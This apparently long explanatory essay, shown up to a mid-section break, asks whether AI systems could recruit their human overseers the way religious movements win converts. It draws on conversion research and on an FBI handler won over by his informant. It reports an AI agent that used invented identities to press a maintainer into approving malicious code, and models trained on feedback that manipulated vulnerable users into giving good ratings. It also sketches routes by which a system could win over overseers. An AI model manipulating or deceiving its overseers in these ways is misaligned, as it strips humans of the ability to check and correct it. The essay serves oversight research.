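# Could AI systems recruit their human overseers the way movements recruit converts?

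## What it would mean for an AI system to recruit an overseer

Companies and governments that build or use advanced AI systems employ people to oversee them. Some of these people score a model's answers during its training. Others try to make it misbehave before release, or read records of what it did after release. An overseer is anyone whose job includes testing, rating, monitoring, correcting or approving an AI system. Many overseers spend long hours in conversation with the system they are checking. In 1965, the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark described how people converted to a religious movement through personal strain, a turning point in life, emotional ties and intensive contact. Could an AI system win an overseer's loyalty in a similar way?

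The question matters because human judgment is one of the checks on AI systems, and in some settings the last one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a critical "and perhaps final" safeguard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards are in place.

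In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise with AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent offered malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI added that in several of the episodes it found, the difference between failure and success was small and depended on human vigilance, and no reliable technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.

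That maintainer had never worked with the agent and had no obligation to it. A reviewer who had worked with it for months, come to think well of it and taken its side might have approved the code with a clear conscience, and the approval would have looked like any other. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* that employees of AI companies might become sincere advocates for a misaligned system, one that pursues goals contrary to those of its developers or users.

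Nobody has confirmed a case in which an AI system deliberately recruited an overseer. The available evidence is about religious converts, human supervisors who came to side with the people they supervised, and members of the public who grew attached to a chatbot or changed their minds after talking to one. Applying this evidence to people who oversee AI means arguing by analogy.

### What overseers do

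Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. The overseer monitors what the system does and intervenes when professional judgment, a fixed criterion or the law calls for it. Interventions can range from correcting one answer to sending the system back for retraining.

Overseeing an AI system involves several different jobs. Raters compare a model's answers and mark the better one, and developers use the marks to train the model further. Red-teamers look for faults by acting as attackers or difficult users. Log readers go through transcripts afterwards. When AISI discovered its incident, its staff reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise using automated scanning and expert reading. A growing number of people supervise agents at work. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that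 users of its coding agent, Claude Code, decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it, which leaves many small choices to the agent.

Someone then has to decide whether to release the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also report that testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. If test results are less conclusive, the decision presumably depends more on what the people making it think of the model.

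These jobs involve very different amounts of contact with the AI system. A red-teamer may talk to a model all day, while a compliance officer may only see reports about it, so some roles are likely to be more exposed than others. Oversight also usually depends on more than one person. Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three layers: people who correct single outputs as they appear, developers who watch performance over longer periods, and compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts. In a hospital, for instance, if a radiologist grew too fond of a scan-reading system, their peers and superiors would still be looking at its error rate.

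### Recruitment and its near relations

Recruitment means winning a person's loyalty so that they act for the recruiter. Several other things can also make an overseer's work benefit an AI system, and they are easy to confuse with recruitment.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions an overseer must meet to reduce risk. The overseer must be able to change the system or its effects (causal power), know enough about the situation to see the risk and how to avert it (epistemic access), be in control of their own actions (self-control), and want to avert the risk (fitting intentions). Oversight fails if any one of these is missing.

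*Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, uses these conditions to sort attacks on oversight staff. Coercion, including blackmail, removes self-control because an outside force determines what the overseer does. Bribery corrupts the overseer's intentions because the overseer acts for money or some other private gain instead of the purpose of the job.

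Recruitment also acts on intentions, so it most resembles bribery. But a bribed overseer knows they have taken a bribe, has a reason to hide it, and can be expected to stop cooperating when the payments stop. A recruited overseer needs no payment and may feel no guilt. Sterz and colleagues argue that their first three conditions, which are the power to act, relevant knowledge and self-control, together make a person morally responsible. A recruited overseer still meets all three, so on this view they remain fully responsible for what they approve. Yet they may sincerely believe that their intentions are as good as ever and that their employer has forgotten the purpose of oversight.

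Simple deception doesn't change an overseer's loyalty. The deceived overseer still works for the employer and still wants to stop the risk, but misunderstands it, so the damage can end when the truth comes out. The agent in AISI's exercise was attempting this kind of deception, along with some social pressure. If the maintainer had approved the code, the agent would have deceived them without winning their support.

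Over-reliance is harder to separate from recruitment, because from outside it can look exactly like partisanship. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of looking for information and thinking it through. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin from October 2026, gives an example. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what, analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and then recommended whether to continue a policy. At each of four points in the analysis there were two defensible options, and, without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

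Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), a summary of the trial, contrasts this with the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. The participants seem to have shared that assumption, since more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain, at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069), just short of the usual threshold for significance.

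None of this requires affection or allegiance. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the participants were convinced or just went along, and the side the agent took was in any case arbitrary. For the study of recruitment, the trial is mainly a warning about evidence. An overseer who keeps approving a system's proposals may be loyal to it or may just be deferring, and the overseer's own account may not settle which.

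An overseer may also change their mind for good reasons. Some restrictions on AI systems are probably mistaken, and a person who works closely with a system is well placed to notice. Distinguishing persuasion from manipulation helps describe this case. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "persuasion" to mean any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

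An AI system could recruit an overseer with or without trickery, and an overseer who agrees with the system has not necessarily been recruited. An overseer who is persuaded that a rule is wrong, tells colleagues so, and would drop the view if the evidence turned against it is still doing the job. Recruitment begins when the overseer starts to value the system's interests for their own sake, and so treats evidence against the system as something to explain away. The boundary is not sharp, and overseers who have been recruited will often think they haven't been.

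People disagree about how much AI persuasion matters outside the laboratory. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that current models can persuade but doubts that this will make as much difference as some people claim, partly because it is hard to get people's attention. That is a fair point about voters and consumers but a much weaker one about overseers, whose employers pay them to give the system their attention. Simon also points out that people's existing views are hard to change, which applies to overseers as much as to anyone else.

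### Five steps from liking to action

Between enjoying a model's company and bending a safety decision in its favour there is a long way to go, and evidence about one part of the way is easily taken for evidence about the whole. Five steps mark it out:

1. Liking. The overseer finds the system pleasant, funny or good to work with.
2. Attachment. The tie itself has come to matter. The overseer looks forward to the contact and would feel the system's withdrawal or replacement as a loss.
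3. Changed belief. The overseer now holds something about the system that they did not hold before, such as that it is trustworthy, that it can suffer, or that the limits on it are unjust.
4. Loyalty. The system's interests weigh with the overseer in their own right, even against those of the employer or the public.
5. Action in the job on the AI's behalf. The overseer gives a kinder rating, leaves a fault out of a report, relaxes a restriction or argues for a release, and does so for the system's sake.

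The order is not fixed. Someone might be argued into a belief about a system before feeling anything for it, and scholars of religious movements disagree about the sequence. A person can also stop at any point. Plenty of people like a chatbot without changing their beliefs about it, and a researcher may believe that AI systems deserve moral consideration and still test them rigorously.

Only the last two steps together amount to recruitment, because the definition requires both loyalty and action that results from it. The analysts in the coin-flip trial acted in line with the agent's leaning in their own professional work, but there is no sign that they first became attached or loyal to it. Conversion requires more than recruitment, namely a lasting change in beliefs, identity and loyalties that also shows in conduct. An overseer might do one favour for a system they had grown fond of and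 regret it within the week, without ever having been a convert.

Researchers who study AI influence also distinguish belief from action. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to rate their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model, then gave them two tasks, one asking for a commitment in principle and the other for a commitment of money. They point out that most earlier work measured only changes in belief. The gap between belief and action is likely to be even wider for overseers, because an action at work usually has to pass through procedures and colleagues, and can lead to the person losing their job.

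### Three routes

An overseer could arrive at the fifth step in at least three ways, which differ in what is going on inside the system.

The system may plan to win over an overseer who stands in the way of its goal. This most closely resembles a movement sending out missionaries, and it requires the most of the system, which would need a stable aim, some understanding of the person and the means to keep up the effort over many conversations. The agent in AISI's exercise had some of these. It looked into the people who could approve its code, and it changed its approach when someone challenged it. But AISI attributes the behaviour to the agent pursuing its assigned task under deliberately permissive test conditions, and could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world. The episode also lasted about three days, and loyalty generally takes longer to develop.

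A second possibility is that a model wins over its overseers without any plan concerning oversight. Developers often train models on human approval, and a model trained that way may learn to do whatever wins approval. Dassanayake and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Williams and colleagues in which models optimised for user feedback learned to manipulate vulnerable users into giving good ratings, while behaving properly with everyone else. Raters are exposed to this more or less by definition, since the training rewards their approval. But a good rating requires, at most, that the rater like the model. If a rater became attached or loyal, that would be a by-product, with nothing in the system resembling an intention to recruit.

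In the third case the system has no aim, and people recruit themselves or one another. An overseer reads a character into a model's replies and grows devoted to it, or a group of colleagues talk one another into a shared conviction about it. Oversight can also weaken less dramatically. *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026), an article in the magazine SUCCESS, summarises research which found that managers scrutinise AI systems less when they regard them as "employees" than when they regard them as tools. People give an AI agent a name and a place on the organisation chart, and they scrutinise it less as a result. This is far short of loyalty, but it shows that oversight can weaken without any effort by the system.

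The routes can overlap, and a friendly transcript may look much the same under all of them, but they call for different precautions. Tests for hidden goals in a model could in principle expose a plan to recruit an overseer. If the model merely echoes an overseer's own enthusiasm, those tests would find nothing, and the only way to detect the problem would be to examine the overseers themselves.

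## The Unification Church study and later tests of its conversion model

Sociologists of religion have spent about sixty years studying how movements win people over, and much of their work traces back to a study of one small group on the West Coast of the United States. In *Becoming a World-Saver*, Lofland and Stark (1965) studied 21 people who had come to believe that God would restore the world to the condition of the Garden of Eden by 1967. They changed all the names, but the group was an early American branch of the Unification Church, founded by the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, whose members later became known as Moonies.

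### A group of 21 converts

The movement reached America in 1959 with a missionary whom Lofland and Stark call Miss Lee, a former professor of social welfare from Seoul. She settled in a university town in the Pacific Northwest and won five committed followers in two years. Two women left their husbands and children to follow her, local clergymen and residents objected, and in December 1960 the group moved to a large city. Members typically shared houses and flats, paid their wages from menial jobs into a common fund and spent their free time looking for recruits.

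Lofland and Stark studied the group by taking part in its life from early 1962 to mid-1963, then observed it less closely for another year. They also interviewed the converts' relatives, workmates and employers, and some people who had shown an interest but never joined. They obtained full information on 15 of the 21 converts, and everything they had on the other six also fitted their model. This fit gives the model only limited support, because they had derived it from the same people.

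They compare the model to a funnel. In theory every American was a possible recruit, but each of seven conditions reduced the number until only a handful remained. All seven seem necessary for full conversion, and together they seem to be enough. The conditions usually develop in a set order, but any order works as long as all seven end up active at the same time.

### The seven conditions

The first condition is tension, a long-felt gap between a person's life and the life they think they ought to have. Miss Lee had believed since her teens that God had a special mission for her, and the seminaries where she trained had bitterly disappointed her. Another convert, Merwin, wanted to make a fortune but went bankrupt after the city condemned a house he had bought to rent to students. His friend Elmer wanted to be a man of learning and had twice failed at college. Lofland and Stark thought the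 converts had ordinary problems but felt them more acutely and for longer than most people do.

The model's next condition is a habit of looking for religious answers. Someone with the same troubles might see a psychiatrist or take up radical politics instead, and Lofland and Stark thought the popularity of these alternatives was a major reason the group had so few converts. One former soldier moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital because he couldn't decide which explanation of his problems to accept.

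The person must also have become a religious seeker, someone who finds the established churches inadequate and looks for something better. One young man had attended a Religious Science service in the morning and a fundamentalist one in the evening.

Up to this point, the conditions describe people before they meet the movement. The other four concern the meeting and what follows it.

The fourth condition is a turning point, when old routines have ended or failed and the person can, or must, do something different. Bertha, one of Miss Lee's earliest followers, had just moved to an unfamiliar town. Her neighbour Minnie Mae no longer had a small child at home to look after. A graduate student had just failed the exams required to continue his doctorate. Lofland and Stark argue that such moments make people more aware of their problems and free them to act.

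The fifth is an affective bond with at least one member, which generally came before belief. Miss Lee had moved into the house of the movement's founder because she enjoyed his company, though by her own account she could not yet agree with his message. Lester, the most intellectual of the converts, still had unanswered objections weeks after he had turned his life over to Miss Lee. Lofland and Stark write that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends." Many of these friendships predated the faith. Bertha, for example, was already friends with her neighbours Minnie Mae and Alice, and Alice's husband, Merwin, worked with Elmer.

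The sixth condition concerns outside attachments, meaning ties to non-members that might keep a person from converting. Most converts had nobody close enough to notice the change in them. When they did, the outcome was uncertain. A newly married student grew close to Lester and Miss Lee and began to accept their teaching. His wife tried to accept it too but couldn't. One night he rushed in before a prayer meeting and announced in tears that he was finished with the group. He still thought its message was probably true, and his belief took months to fade.

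A person who meets these six conditions becomes what Lofland and Stark call a verbal convert, someone who sincerely professes the belief but takes no active part. They counted four such people. A total convert also shows commitment through actions. Verbal converts become total converts through the seventh condition, intensive interaction, which means daily and even hourly contact with fully committed members. This contact helped new believers use the doctrine to interpret everyday events and kept reminding them that the cause needed help. Miss Lee's first five followers professed belief for many months without doing much about it. They became total converts only after she moved into Alice and Merwin's home, a few dozen yards from Bertha's and Minnie Mae's.

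Lofland and Stark call the end product a "deployable agent", a phrase they take from the sociologist Philip Selznick. It means a person who has put their life at the movement's disposal, so it can send them where it needs them. One German woman needed eleven months of persuasion to give up her private apartment and move in with the group. Within two months of moving in, she went from lukewarm belief to total dedication, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary. Only a deployable agent is of practical use to the recruiter. A verbal convert resembles an overseer who has come to believe that a system deserves more freedom but has done nothing about it.

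### How many attended, joined and stayed

Lofland and Stark mainly studied people who had joined. To find out how often contact with the church led to membership, researchers had to follow everyone who made contact, including those who did not join.

*Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011) describes how Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, came to study the Unification Church. She spent about two years obtaining access on her own terms, with independent funding and a complete list of the British members. She lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time and conducted interviews that usually lasted eight hours or more. She also tracked more than a thousand people who signed up for residential workshops in and around London in 1979. Ninety per cent of them did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years.

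*Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of her book about the research, gives a more exact figure for the people who stayed. Of the people who volunteered for a two-day workshop, 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

This happened despite the members' efforts to win guests over. Sexton describes how members never left guests alone, showered them with affection, gave them no time to reflect and withheld important facts about the church. In Liverpool, somebody flattered Barker by telling her that she had a beautiful nose.

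The American figures are similar. *Psychological induction into the large-group* (Galanter, 1980) reports the results of psychological tests given to people at several points in a 21-day series of workshops. After the first two days 71% dropped out, and only 9% eventually joined. Barker puts the number of participants at 104, so about 30 continued past the opening weekend and about nine joined.

Galanter's comparison of these last two groups bears on the sixth condition. The people who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who dropped out late, but they were no more convinced of its beliefs and felt no closer to the group. This matches the story of the married student, although Galanter compared about nine people with about twenty, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

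The argument over these figures was largely about brainwashing. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, concludes that mind control can hardly explain membership adequately when nine guests in ten do not join and most of the rest soon leave. Some psychologists and psychiatrists continued to defend the idea. Barker objects that they had rarely studied current members and relied heavily on former ones, especially those who had been through "deprogramming", in which hired men kidnapped converts and held them until they renounced the faith. Former members who had left by choice gave considerably milder accounts.

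She seems right that the methods were far from irresistible. But weak methods can still matter if the recruiter can repeat them often or needs very few successes. The church wanted to convert whole countries, and 4% was a poor rate for that purpose. An AI system that needed one approval might need only one sympathetic person in the right job. The 4% rate cannot be applied to people who oversee AI, and it is hard to guess whether their rate would be higher or lower. The workshop guests had volunteered for a weekend of religious teaching, which most people would never do. But they could go home after two days, while an overseer may deal with a system for years.

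### Testing the conditions on other movements

The Lofland-Stark model became the most cited account of conversion in sociology, but for more than a decade researchers mostly used it to sort their material without testing it. *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980) examined the model one condition at a time. It studied the American branch of Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist movement whose members chant to a small sacred scroll and try to get others to do the same. David Snow had spent a year and a half in the movement as a nominal convert. He and Cynthia Phillips added interviews with 15 core members and a random sample of 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper, of which 330 had enough detail for most of the comparisons.

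Four years later, Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, compared ten case studies, including the original one and the Nichiren Shoshu one. The others covered groups as different as Hare Krishna, the Mormons and a cult that believed in flying saucers. Greil and Rudy warn that they often had to trust a researcher's judgement and that the studies used different definitions. Their counts are therefore best read as a rough guide.

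#### Tension and religious seeking

The testimonies are weak evidence for the claim about tension, because people who never join a movement have problems too. In 69% of the testimonies the convert described a spiritual problem before joining, such as a lack of purpose, and converts mentioned about three problems each on average. But Snow and Phillips cite a 1957 survey of American adults in which 75% reported problems in raising their children, 41% reported marital problems and 19% had at some time felt close to a nervous breakdown.

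The claim therefore needs a comparison group, and Max Heirich had supplied one in 1977. He studied converts to Catholic Pentecostalism, a revival movement within the Catholic Church, alongside a matched sample of Catholics who had not joined. Greil and Rudy report that many of the converts described high levels of stress, but so did the others, with no significant difference between the two groups. Heirich concluded that stress, at least as he had measured it, was not enough to explain conversion. Unhappiness may still play a part, but the result shows that a researcher who interviews only converts will find plenty of it whether or not it had any influence.

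The evidence for the two religious conditions was weaker. Only 22% of the Nichiren Shoshu converts had looked at their problems in religious terms before joining, or had been religious seekers, while 35% had turned to things like drugs, alcohol, diet or exercise. Greil and Rudy found seekers in six of their ten groups, mainly in those that demanded a complete change of life. They also doubted that a match between old and new beliefs explains much, because people will join movements whose ideas make sense to them, and almost any two world views have something in common.

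#### Turning points

About 72% of the testimonies mention an event that could count as a turning point, such as losing a job, getting divorced or dropping out of school. Snow and Phillips add the 21% who had called themselves hippies or wanderers to reach 93%, which assumes that none of these people also mentioned such an event. Both figures are hard to interpret without a comparison group. Young adults often change jobs, leave school and end relationships, and Snow and Phillips do not report how many of the converts' friends who never took up chanting had done the same.

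The converts also used the term "turning point" differently, usually for the moment after joining when they first felt at one with the movement. A nurse who had been a member for some time dated hers to a convention in San Diego. Snow and Phillips conclude that turning points may make conversion easier, but that what converts call a turning point is often a product of the conversion.

#### Bonds with members

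The evidence for affective bonds is much better. Among the Nichiren Shoshu converts, 82% had come to the movement through someone they already knew (58% through friends and 24% through relatives). Strangers had recruited only two of the 15 most active members of the local group that Snow joined. The remaining 18% of the sample had come in off the street, and Snow's experience with such people suggested that they stayed only if they then made friends in the group. Later research is consistent with these findings. McKinnon writes in *The sociology of conversion narratives* that most converts already know someone in a group when they hear its message, before they accept it.

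Snow and Phillips suggest that friends make such a difference because they bring news of the movement to people who would not otherwise hear of it, make the message more credible and are harder to refuse.

Greil and Rudy found that bonds mattered in eight of the ten groups. The exceptions were the Mormons and the flying saucer cult, whose structure discouraged close ties among its members. They question whether recruits to either group had really been converted, since they saw little sign that the recruits' outlook had changed. Snow and Phillips defend the condition similarly, arguing that the saucer believers had held their basic world view before they met the cult. They may all be right, but if researchers reclassify every case without a bond as something other than conversion, no case can count against the claim that conversion requires a bond.

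The evidence is also limited because the 82% describes only people who joined. Members presumably invited many friends and relatives who never came to a second meeting, and nobody counted them. A tie to a member may be the usual way into a movement even if most people with such a tie never join.

#### Outside attachments

Lofland and Stark's sixth condition failed completely among the Buddhists. Nichiren Shoshu did not ask its members to live together or give up their jobs, and it taught them to regard everyone they knew as a future convert. It also taught them to blame themselves for their misfortunes, which sometimes improved their relationships at home. One young woman began to get on with her roommate after deciding that the faults she had criticised in the roommate were her own. Friends outside the movement were no obstacle to conversion for people like her, and most members had been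 recruited through friendships that predated their conversion.

Greil and Rudy attribute the difference to the kind of group. They found weak or broken outside ties in six of their ten cases, and nearly all six were groups that the public disapproved of and that required a radical break with ordinary life. A person who joins such a group has to withstand the objections of family and old friends, or avoid hearing them. When a group is respectable and its members keep their jobs, the people around them have less reason to object.

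This complicates the idea that a full private life protects people. Friends and relatives outside the group restrain a person only if they know what is going on and disapprove. An overseer's family might not be alarmed by a growing enthusiasm for an AI system, particularly if they liked using it themselves. Colleagues who understood how the enthusiasm was affecting the test reports would be better placed to object.

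#### Intensive interaction

Snow and Phillips consider intensive interaction perhaps the most important condition once a person has met the movement. Nichiren Shoshu organised this interaction carefully, giving each newcomer a personal guide, usually the member who had recruited them. The guide telephoned, visited, answered questions and took the newcomer to meetings and recruiting trips. Members warned one another that a newcomer who lost touch with the guide was likely to drift away.

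Greil and Rudy report intensive interaction in all ten of their cases, which somewhat overstates the result. Their own summary lists no evidence on this point for the Mormons, and in the flying saucer cult they found heavy commitment to the group's goals but little personal contact. Still, no other condition had as much support.

It is less certain that intensive interaction causes conversion. People who join a movement see a lot of its members, so contact may be a result of conversion as well as a cause. McKinnon notes that researchers have argued about this. The order of events in the 1965 study is evidence that contact is a cause, because Miss Lee's followers became active after she moved in, and the German woman became active after moving into the group's house. But someone who agrees to move in with a religious group has already made much of the decision to join.

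Greil and Rudy conclude that the Lofland-Stark model describes one kind of group quite accurately, a stigmatised one that takes over its members' lives. They argue that there are as many conversion processes as there are kinds of organisation, and that researchers would do better to study how an organisation arranges contact among its members than to look for a better list of conditions.

### The problem of hindsight

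Almost everything researchers know about converts' earlier lives comes from the converts. One Nichiren Shoshu member recalled that he had thought he was "pretty cool" before joining, and found out only after chanting for a while that he had been a total loser. Another said he had been unaware of having any problems until he joined and they were solved. Before joining, both men would presumably have told a researcher that they had few problems. Snow and Phillips argue that conversion gives people a new way of interpreting their lives, which they apply to the past as well as the present.

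McKinnon extends the argument using the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur's three-volume study of narrative. A story needs something to go wrong at the start and a main character whose qualities make the ending plausible, and it often has a moment of recognition when everything falls into place. McKinnon points out that Lofland and Stark's conditions follow this pattern closely. Tension is the trouble at the start, religious seeking makes the ending plausible, and the turning point brings the recognition. He suspects that Lofland and Stark partly mistook the structure of a story for the stages of a process.

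This can happen without anyone lying. The same person will choose different events from their past when applying for a job than when filing for divorce, even in the same week. Converts also learn from their movement how to tell their story, and they tell it often. Jehovah's Witnesses tend to describe a slow, undramatic recognition of the truth. Modern pagans often say they had always been pagans, although most used to practise another religion.

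People who leave a movement also reinterpret their past. Barker notes that most people's accounts of how they converted, or how they stopped believing, become more selective over time.

This weakens the evidence for some conditions more than others. Tension and religious seeking arose before any researcher was present, so the evidence for them rests almost entirely on memory. Bonds and contact develop inside the movement, where Lofland, Stark and Snow could watch them. Lofland and Stark saw converts express doubts about the doctrine while growing attached to the people who taught it. Direct observation is a good reason to trust the later conditions more, though part of their success may come from being easier to see.

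Any inquiry into an overseer who had taken an AI system's side would face the same problem. The overseer might sincerely remember having doubted the employer for years. Investigators would look for a divorce, a missed promotion or a period of loneliness, and would probably find one, but they might also find one in almost any colleague's file.

### Converts who recruit themselves

Lofland's 1966 book on the same group suggested, according to Snow and Phillips, that the model applied universally, although the previous year's article had allowed that few of its features might be generalisable. By 1978 he maintained that the model was not meant for wider use. Breschel writes in *Lofland, John* that Lofland saw it as an example of how to develop an account of conversion for one particular movement. Greil and Rudy add that he complained about researchers who applied his model to the group they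 were studying instead of working out their own. He had also noticed that many people with no religious background had been joining the Unification Church since the late 1960s, which is hard to reconcile with the model's second and third conditions.

He now encouraged students to study instead "how people go about converting themselves". The sociologist James Richardson's *Conversion*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, describes what followed as a change of paradigm. Earlier work had treated converts as passive, acted on by deprivation, trauma or the movement's techniques. Newer studies found that recruits usually acted of their own will, sometimes compared the alternatives quite systematically, and negotiated over what they would have to do and believe.

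In the 1965 case histories, many of the converts had spent years trying out churches and reading occult books before they heard of Miss Lee. Lofland and Stark conclude that the group had few, if any, advantages over other unusual religions, and that it was simply there, with members who could make friends with people and stay in contact.

A seeker can still be deceived. Lofland and Stark note that the group recruited mainly by attending other people's religious gatherings disguised as seekers. Sexton reports that 18% of American members in Barker's research admitted they had not known they were joining Moon's church until after they had joined. Snow and Phillips reasonably reply to Lofland that people cannot convert themselves to an idea they have never encountered. They may do much of the persuading themselves, but someone first has to show them what they could become and make it seem attractive.

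### What carries over to other settings

Greil and Rudy regard conversion as a form of socialisation, the ordinary process by which people take on the outlook of those around them, and not a specifically religious process. They expect any organisation that wants to change its members' identity to be set up in much the same way. This is the main reason to think the research might apply to a workplace. However, it has not been tested on a non-human recruiter, and the four conditions most likely to matter for an overseer are not equally well supported.

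The evidence that tension causes conversion is weak. Heirich's comparison counts against it, and the many accounts of unhappiness may be distorted by hindsight. Galanter's tests are the best evidence for it, because he gave them while people were still attending the workshops. Greil and Rudy report that the participants scored lower on a scale of well-being than matched people outside the church. This difference may reflect who accepts an invitation to a workshop more than who goes on to join. According to Sexton, Barker found few differences between British members and a control group, although members were more likely to have had a period of low confidence and unhappiness unusually late in youth. Tension may make people somewhat more receptive, but it is too common among other people to identify future converts, which makes selecting overseers by their predispositions less promising.

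The evidence for turning points is somewhat stronger. Greil and Rudy suggest that converts' memories of events are more reliable than their memories of feelings, and other people can often confirm that someone had just moved or lost a job. Clinicians who work on abusive groups also think turning points play a role. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?*, a 2026 survey of Italian psychologists, describes joining as a gradual process in which a life transition, a crisis or loneliness meets a warm offer of belonging. This account is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. Researchers can't tell how much a turning point raises the risk of joining without knowing how many people go through similar changes and join nothing.

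The evidence that bonds matter in conversion is strong by the standards of this research, because researchers found them in very different movements and could observe some of them directly. Applying the finding to AI is harder, because all these bonds were between people, and most existed before the convert became interested in the movement. Studies of converts cannot show whether a person can form an equally strong bond with a model. The closest parallel to the 82% would be an overseer won over by a trusted colleague who already believed in the system. If the analogy holds, an AI system's first sympathiser in a team might matter more than anything the system later told the others.

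Intensive interaction is the most consistent finding, and also the condition that an overseer's job comes closest to meeting. The church had to work hard for contact, and spent eleven months coaxing one woman out of her apartment. A red-teamer or log reader has daily contact with a system as part of the job. But Lofland and Stark meant more than hours of contact. Their converts lived among people who shared the belief, explained each day's events by it and steadied anyone who began to doubt. An overseer who spends the day with a model and then discusses its failures with sceptical colleagues isn't surrounded by believers in this way. The resemblance would be closer in a team that has come to admire the system, or for someone who works alone and discusses their doubts mainly with the model.

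## An FBI informant handler and prison officers won over by those they supervised

Unlike religious converts, AI overseers are paid to monitor what might recruit them. A closer parallel is someone who was assigned to supervise a dangerous person and ended up serving them. The best-documented example is John Connolly, a Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) agent in Boston. From 1975 to 1990 he handled James "Whitey" Bulger, a gangster who informed on other criminals. Connolly's job was to collect what Bulger knew and to monitor what Bulger himself was doing.

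The story came out because Bulger's partner, Stephen Flemmi, asked a court to dismiss charges against him, arguing that the FBI had promised to protect him. After ten months of hearings, Judge Wolf (1999) set out the history of the relationship in a 661-page ruling, *United States v. Salemme*. An appeals court later overruled him on the law, holding that FBI agents have no authority to promise immunity. Neither Connolly nor Bulger testified, so any account of what Connolly felt is an inference from what he did.

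### How the tie began

In the 1960s the FBI made the Mafia its highest priority and needed informants close to the Mafia's leaders. Agent Paul Rico recruited Flemmi in 1965. According to Wolf, Rico treated Flemmi with less caution than a criminal warranted. He encouraged Flemmi to see himself as an ally in a war against the Mafia and promised that the FBI would protect him. Connolly adopted both the attitude and the promise.

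The FBI first tried to recruit Bulger in 1971. The agent got some useful information but decided after several months that Bulger wasn't productive enough and closed the file. Connolly, who came to the Boston office in about 1974, had known Bulger since they were children in South Boston. He approached Bulger during a loansharking investigation in which Bulger was a subject, and Bulger became his informant in September 1975. Bulger later told the head of the Boston office that he had done so partly out of "a close feeling" towards Connolly, because they had grown up in the same neighbourhood with the same sort of childhood problems. He also mentioned his hatred of the Mafia and his gratitude for the way Rico had treated his family while Bulger was in prison.

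One agent had got little out of Bulger and a later one got a great deal, which suggests that the old tie mattered but doesn't prove it. Bulger was under investigation the second time, which may have made a friend in the FBI more attractive. He also had good reason to tell an FBI chief that he felt warmly towards the FBI, and his words are evidence only of his own feelings. The court's findings include no comparable statement from Connolly.

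Connolly set out to recruit Bulger. The FBI instructed its agents to be "dynamic and imaginative" in developing such sources, and friendliness was part of the technique. A red-teamer who builds rapport with a model to find out what it will reveal is doing something similar, and might also find it hard to keep the rapport purely professional.

### What each side gave the other

Bulger and Flemmi gave the FBI some of its greatest successes against the Mafia. In 1980 Connolly and his colleague John Morris asked them to visit the headquarters of the Boston Mafia, which agents considered almost impossible to bug. Bulger was afraid they might be killed there, but they went and came back with a diagram of the premises. The recordings that followed helped convict most of the local leadership in 1986. Flemmi also helped the FBI obtain the warrant for its first recording of a Mafia induction ceremony,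 in 1989.

These convictions also benefited the informants. The Jamaica Observer's *The FBI's dark side exposed* (2002) describes how their organisation, the Winter Hill Gang, took over criminal business in the Boston area while federal prosecutors were destroying its main rival.

In return, Connolly kept other investigators away from them. Wolf found that in 1977 or 1978 Connolly intimidated executives of a vending machine company into dropping an extortion complaint. In 1979 he and Morris persuaded a prosecutor to leave the two informants out of a case about fixed races. Connolly also told them, or confirmed to them, that the state police had bugged a garage they used, and in 1984 he warned them that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) was investigating them. Between them, he and Morris revealed to the two informants the identities of at least a dozen people who were informing for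 the FBI or other agencies.

One of these people was Brian Halloran, who told the FBI in 1982 that Bulger and Flemmi were involved in the murder of a businessman. Wolf found that Morris had Connolly tell the two men what Halloran had said. Halloran was killed about two weeks later. Morris believed Bulger and Flemmi were responsible, but he did not tell the agents investigating the killing that the pair had known about Halloran.

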